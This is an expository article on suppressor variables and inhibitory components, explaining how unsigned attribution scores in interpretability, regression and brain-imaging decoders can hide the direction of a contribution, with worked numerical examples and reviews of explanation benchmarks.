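# Suppressor variables and inhibitory components in unsigned explanations of AI models

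## Suppression, inhibition and scores without a sign

A suppressor variable is an input that improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another input. In the classical case, it is unrelated to the outcome. The term comes from statistics, but AI models raise a similar difficulty on a larger scale, because many of their internal parts lower the score of the answer the model gives or stop other parts from acting. Researchers usually explain an output by computing attributions, which are numbers that measure how much each input or internal part contributed to it. A contribution has a size and a direction, but many attribution methods keep only the size, which produces an unsigned score.

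Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, described a minimal case in which this matters. Two sensors record brain activity. The first picks up a signal of interest *s* together with a disturbance *d*, such as the heartbeat, and the second picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

A model whose score is x₁ − x₂ recovers *s* exactly. The second sensor carries no information about *s* on its own, but the model can't recover *s* without it. Suppose that *s* is +1 in one experimental condition and −1 in the other, and that on some trial *s* is +1 while the heartbeat contributes −3. The first sensor then reads −2, which points to the wrong condition. Subtracting the second sensor's −3 brings the score back to +1.

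Both inputs have a weight of size 1, so a ranking by size ranks them equally. Haufe and colleagues warned against using such weights to locate the signal, since a surgeon who did so might cut the wrong tissue. Suppressors also occur in ordinary photographs. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) gives the example of background regions that reveal the general lighting, which a model can use to correct the brightness of the object it must detect.

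### Contributions inside a language model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from other positions in the text to the current one, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately.

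These parts communicate through a running total called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers and the original embedding, the list of numbers that represents the input token. With h₀ for the embedding and h_L for the stream after the last layer *L*, this gives

h_L = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attn_L + MLP_L),

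where the attention term of each layer is itself the sum of its heads' outputs. In a sum, the only way to take something out is to add its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, clearing away what other layers had written so that the space becomes free again.

The logit of a token depends linearly on the final stream, provided one holds the last rescaling step at its actual value. It therefore splits into one term per component. If c_k is the output of component *k* (counting the embedding as a component) and u_t is the direction in the output layer that belongs to token *t*, then

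logit(t) = Σ_k c_k · u_t.

The term c_k · u_t is the component's direct logit attribution, the signed amount that its output adds to the logit. Gao and Gao (2026) checked this accounting in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, a study of how models learn a labelling task from examples in the prompt. On each prompt, the contributions of all heads and feed-forward blocks added up to the model's logit to within 0.05 nats (the natural-logarithm unit for such scores).

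The readout is the quantity being explained. It may be a single logit, but it is often the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. The difference between the two output directions then replaces u_t.

If three attention heads add +3.0, −2.8 and +0.2 to an answer and nothing else contributes, the readout is 0.4. This is called cancellation, because contributions of opposite sign add up to much less than either side alone. Ranking the heads by absolute size puts the −2.8 head second but doesn't show that it counts against the answer.

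Direct logit attribution is arithmetic on a single run of the model. To find out what depends on a component, researchers intervene on it. In an ablation they remove its output, or replace it with zero or an average, and measure what changes. In activation patching they replace the output with the value that the same component had on another input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts three runs of the model for one such experiment: one on each input and one with the replacement in place. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the effect of a replacement as

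s(S) = M(original run) − M(run with S replaced),

where *S* is a component or group of components and *M* is the readout. A supporter gets a positive number. If nothing else in the model reacts, ablating the second head of the example lifts the readout from 0.4 to 3.2, so its effect is 0.4 − 3.2 = −2.8. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, subtracts the other way round, and there a positive number means that the removal helped the right answer. A sign is therefore useful only to a reader who knows the convention. From many such measurements researchers assemble a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

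### Three meanings of suppression

Researchers use "suppression" for suppressor variables, for components that oppose an answer, and for one part inhibiting another. Removing the part has different consequences in each case.

A suppressor variable is an input whose removal makes predictions worse. If the sensor model loses x₂, its score becomes s + d, and its mean squared error rises from zero to the variance of the heartbeat (assuming the heartbeat averages zero). Such an input need not push against the answer, because the direction of its effect depends on the noise. When the heartbeat is −3, the term −x₂ adds 3 to the score and moves it toward the right condition. When the heartbeat is +3 and s is the same, the term subtracts 3 and moves the score the other way.

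A suppressor can also have a positive weight. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the noise in the two sensors is negatively correlated, so the best linear classifier adds the second sensor and gives it twice the weight of the first. The second sensor alone has a correlation of 0.04 with the condition, compared with 0.83 for the first alone and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

An opposing component is an internal part whose contribution lowers the score of the answer under study. Removing it may raise that score, as with the −2.8 head. Real models have such parts. Gao and Gao call one group of heads "brakes" because they write against the label that appeared most recently in the prompt. Whether a part opposes depends on the readout, and calling it opposing does not imply that it works well or badly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies prompts that forbid the model a certain word,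 with the logit of that word as the readout. In layer 27, on prompts with high pressure toward the word, attention opposed the word, as the instruction required. When the model avoided the word, the feed-forward block added 9.7 and attention subtracted 1.2. When the model failed, the feed-forward block added 12.4 and attention subtracted 0.8.

Inhibition means that one part of a model reduces the activity of another, rather than lowering an answer's score directly. A much-studied example uses texts that name two people, repeat one of the names and break off where the other belongs. If Alice and Bob go shopping together and Bob then hands a drink to somebody, the language model GPT-2 small should continue with "Alice". *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) retraces the circuit that earlier researchers had found for this task. In it, "name mover" heads copy a name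 to the output. "S-inhibition" heads suppress the repeated name by acting on the name movers' queries, which determine the positions those heads attend to. This inhibition favours the right answer, but direct logit attribution gives the S-inhibition heads no credit for it, because they act through the name movers rather than by adding to the readout themselves.

Gao and Gao found another kind of inhibitory signal. The attention weights of a head must add up to one, so heads with nothing to retrieve place their attention on the first position of the prompt. When a label has occurred twice, a signal from earlier layers reduces the attention on that position, so the heads attend to the labels instead and retrieval begins.

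### How a score loses its sign

Three operations remove a sign: taking the absolute value, taking a square or a norm (the length of a vector), and clipping negative values to zero. Their results for the three heads are below.

| Head | Signed contribution | Absolute value | Square | Negatives clipped to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3.0 | 3.0 | 9.00 | 3.0 |
| B | −2.8 | 2.8 | 7.84 | 0 |
| C | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
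| Total | +0.4 | 6.0 | 16.88 | 3.2 |

Methods that search for circuits often use absolute values. Barez and colleagues describe a widely used automatic method, ACDC, which patches each connection in the model in turn and deletes it if the absolute change in the readout falls below a threshold. A connection that works strongly against the answer therefore stays in the circuit, but nothing in the circuit distinguishes it from one that supports the answer.

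Squares enter through measures of prediction error. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what several attribution methods do with a more general version of the two-sensor model. Let *c* be the correlation between the noise in the two inputs, and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of that noise. The best classifier gives x₂ the weight −αcσ₁/σ₂, where α is a positive constant, so the weight changes sign when *c* does. Setting this weight to zero raises the squared error by

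α²c²σ₁²,

which is the same for *c* and −*c*. Permutation importance, which shuffles the values of an input among the examples, gives twice that amount. Both scores reveal that the model relies on x₂, and both lose the direction.

Chen and colleagues measure how strongly a component influences a feed-forward block by the norm of a vector, which has no sign, because they consider both positive and negative inputs to the block meaningful. For input tokens, their method gives signed scores, positive where a token pushed the prediction up and negative where it pushed it down. They contrast this with Information Flow Routes, whose token scores are non-negative by construction and do not depend on which output token is being explained.

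Clipping discards more than the other operations because it removes head B from the explanation entirely. The remaining scores add up to 3.2, eight times the actual readout.

In real models, the choice among these totals greatly changes how many components are needed to account for a prediction. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counts how many of the 46,080 feed-forward units and attention channels in a small language model are needed to reach 90 per cent of the total contribution to a predicted token. For the same model, predictions and underlying contributions, the median was 53 components with the signed sum as the total, 11,974 with negatives clipped to zero, and 23,971 with absolute values.

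Even when the sign is kept, adding or averaging values can hide activity altogether. Heads A and B each move the readout by around 3, but together they contribute +0.2, the same as head C alone. Wang measured such a case in a model with 410 million parameters. Ablating a group of supporting heads changed the readout by −0.25, ablating a group of opposing heads changed it by +0.29, and ablating both changed it by +0.00. Someone who had tested only the combined group would have had little reason to think it did anything.

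Averages over inputs have the same weakness. If the heartbeat averages zero, so does the contribution of x₂ over many trials, even though the sensor model fails without it. Similarly, a head that adds 2 to the readout on half of all prompts and subtracts 2 on the other half has an average effect of 0, although the average size of its effect is 2. "Specificity", one of the measures that Barez and colleagues propose for judging explanations, averages the signed effects and then takes the absolute value, so this head would score zero. Another, "behavioural coverage", is the share of prompts on which the absolute effect reaches a threshold, so with a threshold of 1 the same head would score 100%. Even with both scores, a reader could not tell which prompts the head helps and which it harms.

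### What should an explanation report?

How an explanation treats an input like x₂, or a head that contributes −2.8, matters in audits for discrimination. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that a protected attribute can receive high importance only because the model removes variance related to that attribute from other, informative inputs. An auditor who has only an importance score for an applicant's sex, for example, could not tell whether the model treats sex as evidence about the applicant or uses it to correct another input.

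Researchers have answered in four ways. Some, including Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, hold that only variables statistically related to the outcome are important, so any credit to x₂ is a false positive. Others hold that an explanation must show whatever the model uses, which includes x₂ because changing it changes the score. Much of the work on circuits measures importance by the size of a part's effect, regardless of its sign. A fourth view is that an explanation should report the sign of each contribution and the positive and negative totals, which for the three heads means +3.2 and −2.8 as well as the net of 0.4.

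## Suppressor variables in regression

Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of other variables, called predictors, and chooses the weights that minimize the squared errors. *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) traces the idea of suppression to 1939, when Mendershausen called suppressors "clearing variates". In 1941 the psychologist Paul Horst gave them their present name. He divided predictors into "prediction variables", which correlate appreciably with the outcome, and "suppression variables", which hardly correlate with it but correlate substantially with the prediction variables.

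Horst later illustrated this with pilots. Technical ability predicted their navigational skill, and verbal ability was almost uncorrelated with that skill. But verbal ability correlated with technical ability, and adding it to the regression substantially improved the prediction. A plausible explanation is that technical scores partly reflect how well a candidate handles the wording of a test, which doesn't help with navigating. The regression gave verbal ability a negative weight, which subtracted that part of the technical score.

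People tend to describe themselves favourably, so psychologists designing questionnaires built scales to measure this tendency, hoping to use them as suppressors that would remove its effect from the other answers. The results were disappointing, and Wiggins concluded in a 1973 review that even successful suppressors seemed to improve prediction no more than a conventional extra predictor would have.

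Meanwhile, the concept broadened. Lubin asked in 1957 whether a variable could act as a suppressor even if it correlated positively with the outcome. In 1974 Conger proposed a definition that allows this. Under his definition, a suppressor is a variable that increases the predictive validity of other variables, as measured by the size of their regression weights, when it is added to the regression. Pandey and Elliott quote Conger as saying that a suppressor "is not defined by its own regression weight".

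### The formulas for two predictors

Let y be the outcome and x₁ and x₂ the predictors, all rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Three correlations then determine the whole regression: r₁ between x₁ and y, r₂ between x₂ and y, and r₁₂ between the two predictors. The best prediction of y is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with the weights

b₁ = (r₁ − r₁₂r₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

b₂ = (r₂ − r₁₂r₁) / (1 − r₁₂²).

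The share of the outcome's variance that this prediction accounts for is

R² = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂.

If x₁ were the only predictor, its weight would be r₁ and R² would be r₁². The numerator of b₁ corrects r₁ for what x₁ shares with x₂. The denominator is the share of one predictor's variance that the other does not explain.

When the predictors are uncorrelated, each weight equals the corresponding correlation, and R² is r₁² + r₂². More often, predictors overlap in what they tell about the outcome, and both weights shrink. Suppression goes the other way. Rearranging the formulas gives

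b₁ = r₁ − r₁₂b₂,

so if r₁ is positive, b₁ exceeds it exactly when r₁₂ and b₂ have opposite signs. Allison (2022), in *When Do Suppressor Effects Occur?*, admits to having long believed that suppression required a conflict of signs among the three correlations. In fact it can occur when all three are positive, because b₂ can be negative even then.

### Classical, negative and reciprocal suppression

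The table compares ordinary overlap with the three main types of suppression.

| Case | r₁ | r₂ | r₁₂ | b₁ | b₂ | R² | r₁² + r₂² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary overlap | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Classical | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.59 | −0.16 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Reciprocal | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

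The classical case is Horst's. Here b₁ is 0.5/0.64 = 0.78 and b₂ is −0.3/0.64 = −0.47. Adding a variable that has no correlation with the outcome raises R² from 0.25 to 0.39. The reason becomes visible when one writes the prediction as

0.78 × (x₁ − 0.6x₂).

The term 0.6x₂ is the part of x₁ that x₂ predicts. Subtracting it from x₁ leaves a remainder that correlates 0.625 with the outcome, compared with 0.5 for x₁ itself. If three pilots all score one standard deviation above average on the technical test, and their verbal scores are one standard deviation below average, average, and one above, the regression predicts navigational skill of 1.25, 0.78 and 0.31. The prediction is higher for pilots with lower verbal scores because verbal ability contributed less to their technical scores.

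In negative suppression, the second predictor correlates positively with the outcome but receives a negative weight. With r₂ = 0.2, b₂ is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.64 = −0.16. The 0.3 is the correlation x₂ would have with the outcome if they were related only through x₂'s overlap with x₁. The actual correlation is lower, so among people with the same x₁, those with a higher x₂ tend to have a lower outcome.

An unsigned score cannot distinguish this case, where x₂ corrects the evidence from x₁, from ordinary overlap, where x₂ adds evidence. The coefficient b₂ is +0.16 when r₂ is 0.4 (overlap) and −0.16 when r₂ is 0.2 (suppression). The gain in R² from adding x₂ is b₂²(1 − r₁₂²), which is 0.016 in both cases.

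Reciprocal suppression does not require a negative weight. Both predictors correlate positively with the outcome but negatively with each other, so each predictor's correlation with the outcome understates its contribution. If those correlations are 0.4 and 0.3, and the predictors correlate at −0.3 with each other, the standardized regression weights are 0.49/0.91 = 0.54 and 0.42/0.91 = 0.46, both larger than the corresponding correlations.

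The same thing also happens when two predictors correlate positively with each other but have opposite relations to the outcome. Pandey and Elliott give an example from Paulhus and colleagues' study of aggression among more than 4,000 students. Shame and guilt tend to occur together, but shame was associated with more aggression and guilt with less. Including both in one regression raised shame's weight from 0.10 to 0.21 and changed guilt's from −0.13 to −0.23.

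Pandey and Elliott also describe a nearly classical case, in which Walker predicted the salaries of administrators in education. The administrators' education level correlated with salary at only 0.010 at public institutions and 0.014 at private ones, but it received a statistically significant negative weight. Adding it raised R² from 0.26 to 0.28 at public institutions and from 0.22 to 0.36 at private ones. Pandey and Elliott describe it as common practice to discard every variable without a significant correlation before running the regression. Doing so here would have excluded education level.

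### Causal paths of opposite sign

So far the weights have described prediction only. MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood (2000) connected suppression with mediation, in which one variable affects an outcome by way of another, the mediator. The total effect is then

total effect = direct effect + (effect on the mediator × effect of the mediator on the outcome).

In inconsistent mediation, the direct effect and the effect through the mediator have opposite signs. If they are about equal in size, the total effect is close to zero.

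In a made-up example, exercise burns energy but also makes people hungry. With all variables again in standard deviations, one more unit of exercise directly lowers weight gain by 0.47. It also raises food intake by 0.6, and each unit of food intake raises weight gain by 0.78. The path through food contributes 0.6 × 0.78 = +0.47, so the total effect of exercise is zero. A researcher who looked only at exercise and weight gain would find no relation. Adding food intake to the regression would reveal the direct effect of −0.47.

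Food intake correlates 0.5 with weight gain and 0.6 with exercise, while exercise correlates 0 with weight gain. These correlations fit the classical case. Exercise looks the same in the regression as Horst's verbal ability, although exercise affects weight gain along two paths and verbal ability does not affect its outcome.

A confounder, a common cause of a predictor and the outcome, can produce the same correlations. Suppose that doctors give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients. If severity raises the dose by 0.6 and later symptoms by 0.78, and the drug lowers symptoms by 0.47, then dose and symptoms are uncorrelated. *Suppressor Effects*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, gives a similar example about Head Start, an American preschool programme for poor children. Participation raises achievement, but participants do worse at school than richer children who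 did not take part, so participation is negatively correlated with achievement. Among children from similar economic backgrounds, the correlation would be positive.

| x₁, x₂ and y | Source of the correlations | Effect on y of raising x₂ by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical score, verbal ability, navigational skill | Verbal ability raises the technical score but not the skill | 0 |
| Food intake, exercise, weight gain | Exercise raises food intake and burns energy | 0 in total; −0.47 at constant food intake |
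| Severity of illness, dose, later symptoms | Sicker patients receive higher doses, and the drug works | −0.47 |

All three rows have the same correlations, weights and R², so choosing among them requires knowledge from outside the regression, such as which variable came first or the result of an experiment.

The choice between prediction and causal estimation also determines whether a suppressor belongs in the regression. Suppose a technical score has no causal effect on navigational skill, and the two correlate only because both depend on a common aptitude. For prediction, one should include verbal ability, the suppressor, because it raises R². But including it worsens the estimate of the technical score's causal effect, moving it from 0.5 to 0.78 when the true effect is zero. Researchers in causal inference call this bias amplification and advise against adding such variables when estimating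 causal effects.

### Disagreements over the definition

When Tzelgov and Henik (1991), in *Suppression situations in psychological research*, took stock of the subject, researchers had been extending Horst's concept for fifty years. The resulting definitions do not pick out the same cases. Darlington's, from 1968, asks for a negative weight although no predictor correlates negatively with the outcome. Velicer's, from 1978, ignores the weights and asks whether R² exceeds the sum of what the predictors explain separately, which for two predictors is r₁² + r₂². Applied to the three cases above, the definitions give these verdicts:

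| Definition | Classical | Negative | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horst: almost no correlation with the outcome | yes | no | no |
| Darlington: negative weight without a negative correlation | yes | yes | no |
| Conger: larger weight for another predictor | yes | yes | yes |
| Velicer: R² above the separate contributions | yes | no | yes |

Shieh (2006), in *Suppression Situations in Multiple Linear Regression*, proved that every case of suppression under Velicer's definition is also one under Conger's, but not the reverse. In the negative case, adding x₂ raises b₁ from 0.5 to 0.59, which meets Conger's definition, but R² is only 0.27, less than the 0.29 that the separate contributions add up to, so the case fails Velicer's. Shieh saw practical advantages in Velicer's definition, which is based on shares of explained variance. With two predictors, suppression under this definition is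 also always mutual, so nobody has to decide which predictor is the suppressor. Under Conger's definition it can be one-sided. In the negative case, x₂ enlarges the weight of x₁, but x₁ shrinks the weight of x₂ from 0.2 to 0.16 in size.

In *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, Friedman and Wall (2005) sorted out the cases but made the terminology more confusing. They held r₁ and r₂ fixed, let r₁₂ vary over all its possible values, and divided that range into regions. According to *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022), which describes software for simulating such data, Friedman and Wall use "enhancement" where R² exceeds r₁² + r₂² and reserve "suppression" for a region where it does not but b₂ has the opposite sign to r₂. Classical and reciprocal suppression therefore count as enhancement. Negative suppression is the only one of the three cases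 they would call suppression, and also the only one that Velicer's definition excludes.

With more than two predictors, whether a variable counts as a suppressor also depends on which models are compared. Suppose a predictor has a weight of 0.5 alone, 0.3 when a second predictor is added, and 0.4 when a third is added. The third predictor raises the weight, but not above its original value. Pandey and Elliott call this relative suppression, as opposed to absolute suppression, where the weight ends up larger than it was alone.

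### Unstable weights

The sign of a suppressor's weight often rests on a small difference between correlations, and a small sample may not measure that difference well. In the negative case, b₂ is negative because 0.2 is less than 0.3. The usual formula for the standard error of a weight with two predictors and *n* people is

√[(1 − R²) / ((n − 3)(1 − r₁₂²))].

With 50 people, the standard error is 0.16, as large as the weight, so another sample of that size could easily produce a positive weight. It takes about 190 people to bring the weight to two standard errors from zero. The sign is more certain in the classical case, where the weight of −0.47 is more than three standard errors from zero with 50 people.

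Highly correlated predictors make the problem much worse. Nazifi and Fadishei simulated data in which two predictors had correlations of 0.07 and −0.03 with the outcome and 0.994 with each other. The regression gave them weights of 9.48 and −9.46, and R² was 0.997. The predictors were almost useless separately but predicted the outcome almost perfectly together, because nearly all the information was in the difference between them. That difference has a variance of 0.012, and independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each predictor would add 0.005 to it.

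Christensen, in a comment on *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression*, doubted that anyone should trust such a fit. When two predictors are nearly the same, small errors in them can determine the direction of their difference, and this direction may match the outcome in one data set by chance. Christensen knew of no way to distinguish a chance match from a real relation except to collect more data.

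The common procedures for automatic variable selection can all miss suppression. They add or drop one predictor at a time, depending on whether it significantly improves the fit, but Shieh showed that the conditions for suppression differ from those for significance. A procedure that starts with no predictors would probably reject both variables in the simulated example, since neither improves the fit much without the other.

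### From regression to neural networks

In neural networks, as in regression, a variable's usefulness depends on the other variables. Screening inputs or internal parts one at a time by their correlation with the right answer can therefore discard a suppressor. For this reason, the classical case of suppression is now used to test explanation methods.

The comparison of R² with and without a variable does not carry over as easily to ablation. In regression, the researcher refits the weights after dropping a variable. In an ablation, the rest of the network keeps the weights it learned with the missing part present. In the classical case, the full regression leaves 0.61 of the outcome's variance unexplained. Dropping x₂ and refitting returns b₁ to 0.5 and raises the unexplained share to 0.75. Setting x₂ to zero and keeping b₁ at 0.78 raises the squared error to 0.83. The increase with refitting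 measures what x₂ adds to the information available, while the increase without refitting measures how much this particular model relies on x₂.

A regression weight is also the same for every case, whereas the effect of a network component can change in size and sign from one input to the next. But researchers can change one internal value in a network, run it again and see which paths carry the effect, including paths that cancel. They often cannot do this with patients or pilots. These experiments show how a model computes its output, but if the model predicts symptoms from severity and dose, they do not show whether the drug works.

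A negative weight alone does not show suppression in either setting. If r₁ is 0.5, r₂ is −0.4 and the predictors are uncorrelated, b₂ is −0.4, but b₁ stays at 0.5 and x₂ removes nothing from x₁. A high x₂ just predicts a low outcome. The sign of a weight also depends on how one scores the variable. If Horst had counted wrong answers on the verbal test instead of right ones, the weight of −0.47 would have become +0.47 and every prediction would have stayed the same. To call a network component a suppressor, one has to show that another component carries variation irrelevant to the right answer and that the suppressor removes it. One cannot tell from an attention head's contribution of −2.8 whether the head is correcting another head's error or providing evidence for a different answer.

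## The view that only variables related to the outcome are important

When an explanation marks a brain region as important for predicting a disease, most readers conclude that the region has something to do with the disease. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, hold that an explanation must justify this conclusion. They state the requirement as a condition:

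Xⱼ is important ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are statistically dependent,

where Xⱼ is an input, Y is the outcome, and dependence means that knowing one changes the probabilities of the other. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a model may ignore an input that is related to the outcome. A classical suppressor never meets the condition, so any credit it receives is a false positive.

Proponents of this view accept that models use suppressors and predict better as a result, but they are concerned about what people infer from importance scores. In the medical example of Wilming and colleagues, a disease raises the level of a marker in the body, and the healthy level differs between the sexes. Suppose the healthy level is 10 in men and 13 in women, and the disease adds 2. An ill man then has a level of 12 and a healthy woman 13, so no threshold on the marker separates the ill from the healthy.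 A model that first subtracts 3 for women diagnoses everyone correctly, even though the disease is equally common in both sexes.

A clinician who sees that sex influences the model may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease. Another clinician, who knows that sex does not affect the risk, may wrongly conclude that the model is unreliable. An explanation that assigned no importance to sex would have prevented both mistakes.

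### Filters and patterns

The argument comes from brain imaging, where researchers train decoders to infer from many sensors what a person perceives or does. A forward model describes how a brain signal *s* produces the sensor readings. A backward model, such as a decoder, recovers the signal from the readings:

forward: x = a·s + noise

backward: ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The vector *a* is a pattern whose entries show how strongly the signal appears at each sensor. The vector *w* is a filter, a set of weights for isolating the signal. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) call such weights "extraction filters" in *Parameter interpretation, regularization and source localization in multivariate linear models*.

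In the heartbeat example, the signal reaches only the first sensor, so the pattern is (1, 0), but the filter is (1, −1). A filter has to remove noise as well as pick up the signal, so it may put a large weight on a sensor that the signal never reaches. This doesn't matter for a brain–computer interface, which only needs the signal, but it misleads anyone who uses the weights to locate the source.

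Haufe and colleagues showed how to compute the pattern from the filter. One multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs and divides by the variance of the model's score:

a = Cov(x)·w / Var(ŝ).

The product Cov(x)·w is the covariance of each input with the score. In the heartbeat example, the score equals *s*, which has zero covariance with the second sensor. The correction requires data as well as the model, because one cannot tell from the weights alone which inputs vary together.

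Brain researchers still use this correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a 2026 study of magnetic brain recordings, applies it because a decoder's raw weights may only cancel correlated noise. The study then takes the absolute values of the resulting patterns because their signs can depend on arbitrary choices, such as how the classes are labeled. Its maps therefore correct for suppressors but are still unsigned.

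### How a useless input gets the larger weight

A short derivation gives the best weights in the more general two-sensor model of Wilming and colleagues. The outcome y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs are

x₁ = y + n₁, x₂ = n₂.

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation *c*. To find the best linear classifier, fix the weight of x₁ at 1 and let *v* be the weight of x₂. The score is then

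x₁ + v·x₂ = y + (n₁ + v·n₂).

The outcome enters the score in the same way whatever *v* is, so the best *v* is the one that leaves the least noise. The variance of the noise is

σ₁² + 2vcσ₁σ₂ + v²σ₂²,

which is smallest when v = −cσ₁/σ₂. The best weights are therefore proportional to (1, −cσ₁/σ₂).

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the weight of x₂ is −0.8 × √(0.8/0.5) = −1.01. Although x₂ carries no information about the outcome, its weight is slightly larger in absolute value than that of the input that carries all of it. The weight is correct, because using x₂ reduces the noise variance from 0.80 to 0.29 and raises the share of correct answers from 87% to 97%.

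The covariance correction removes the credit. The variance of x₁ is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, that of x₂ is 0.5, and their covariance is 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.506. Multiplying by the weights gives

for x₁: 1.8 × 1 + 0.506 × (−1.012) = 1.288

for x₂: 0.506 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1.012) = 0.

The variance of the score is also 1.288, so the pattern is (1, 0), exactly the way the outcome entered the data. (The formula that Wilming and colleagues print uses the covariance of the noise alone. With the same weights it gives 0.288 for x₁ and the same zero for x₂.)

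Two kinds of plot show why some explanation methods assign importance to x₂ and others do not. Both show the average score for a given value of x₂, say 1. A partial dependence plot sets x₂ to 1 in every case and leaves x₁ unchanged. Since x₁ averages zero, the average score is −1.01. An M-plot averages only over cases in which x₂ is already 1. In those cases x₁ averages 1.01 because the two inputs share noise, so the effects of x₁ and x₂ cancel and the average score is zero.

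Methods that change x₂ while ignoring its correlation with x₁ assign importance to the suppressor, x₂. They include permutation importance, the usual form of SHAP (which uses game theory to divide a prediction among the inputs) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the outputs for altered copies of one input). Counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change that would flip a decision, also assign importance to x₂. For the input (1, 0), the nearest point on the decision boundary is (0.51, 0.50), so the explanation would recommend changing x₂ slightly more than x₁, although only x₁ is related to the outcome. The methods that give x₂ exactly zero importance, such as the pattern and the M-plot, all use the correlations in the training data.

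Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that exact independence is rare outside such examples. If x₂ also contained a small part of the outcome, 0.05·y, its best weight would be −0.98 instead of −1.01. The classifier would use x₂ almost exactly as before, but x₂ would now meet the condition for importance, and the condition does not limit how much importance an explanation may assign to it. The pattern handles this case better because it gives x₂ a score of 0.05.

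### Why a minus sign does not meet the objection

Reporting the weight as −1.01 instead of 1.01 restores information lost in an unsigned score. But it does not answer the objection, because the correct score under this view is zero, and −1.01 is as far from zero as 1.01.

The sign of a weight does not identify suppressors either, because a suppressor's weight is positive when the noise in the two inputs is negatively correlated. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives a simpler example with two measures of how strongly brain regions are connected. One equals the outcome minus some noise, and the other equals the noise. Their sum equals the outcome, so both have a weight of +1, and the weights do not distinguish them.

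A negative sign can make the misunderstanding worse, because people usually read it as evidence against the outcome. LIME's developers illustrated their method with a model that diagnoses a patient with flu. In their example, sneezing and headache count for the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Wilming and colleagues consider this reading unjustified, because LIME cannot rule out that a symptom is a suppressor. In the marker example, a signed explanation would list "female: −3". A clinician could easily take this to mean that women are less likely to have the disease, whereas an unsigned score of 3 would not have indicated a direction.

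### Benchmarks with known answers

Researchers can use this condition to test explanation methods, because they can generate data in which they know which inputs are related to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 data sets of 1,000 images, each 8 × 8 pixels. The class of an image affected pixels in the upper left and lower left corners. A random disturbance, unrelated to the class, affected the upper left and upper right corners. The upper right corner was therefore useful only for removing the disturbance from the upper left.

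They trained linear classifiers and compared the absolute importance scores with the pixels that were truly related to the class. Their main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen related pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The results for averaged maps fell into three groups:

| Methods | Performance with a strong signal |
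|---|---|
| LIME and two versions of permutation importance | around 0.6 |
| SHAP, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), deep Taylor decomposition | moderate |
| Covariance pattern, FIRM, PatternNet, PatternAttribution | close to 1 |

LRP passes a network's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the inputs. Deep Taylor decomposition is a related method. FIRM measures how much the average score varies with an input, and PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend the covariance correction to neural networks. LRP and the permutation methods assigned more importance to the upper right corner than to the lower left, although the lower left contained an almost undisturbed signal. The classifiers were nearly perfect at this signal strength.

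This result follows partly from the benchmark's design, which defines the right answer as association with the class, and the covariance pattern measures association. In this linear setting, even the covariance of each pixel with the class labels would give a near-perfect map, without any model. The benchmark therefore proves that LIME and the permutation methods do not measure association, but it can't prove that an explanation should. Two of the best methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, also had a weakness, because their maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and had little to do with the image itself.

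*XAI-TRIS* moved the test to non-linear problems. Its 64 × 64-pixel images contain a T-shaped or L-shaped figure on a noisy background. In some data sets the figures have fixed positions, and in others the researchers moved and rotated them at random. To create suppressors, they blurred the background noise so that neighbouring pixels varied together. A classifier could then estimate the noise on the figure from the pixels beside it. The researchers tested sixteen explanation methods and compared them with simple edge detectors, which process the image without access to the classifier.

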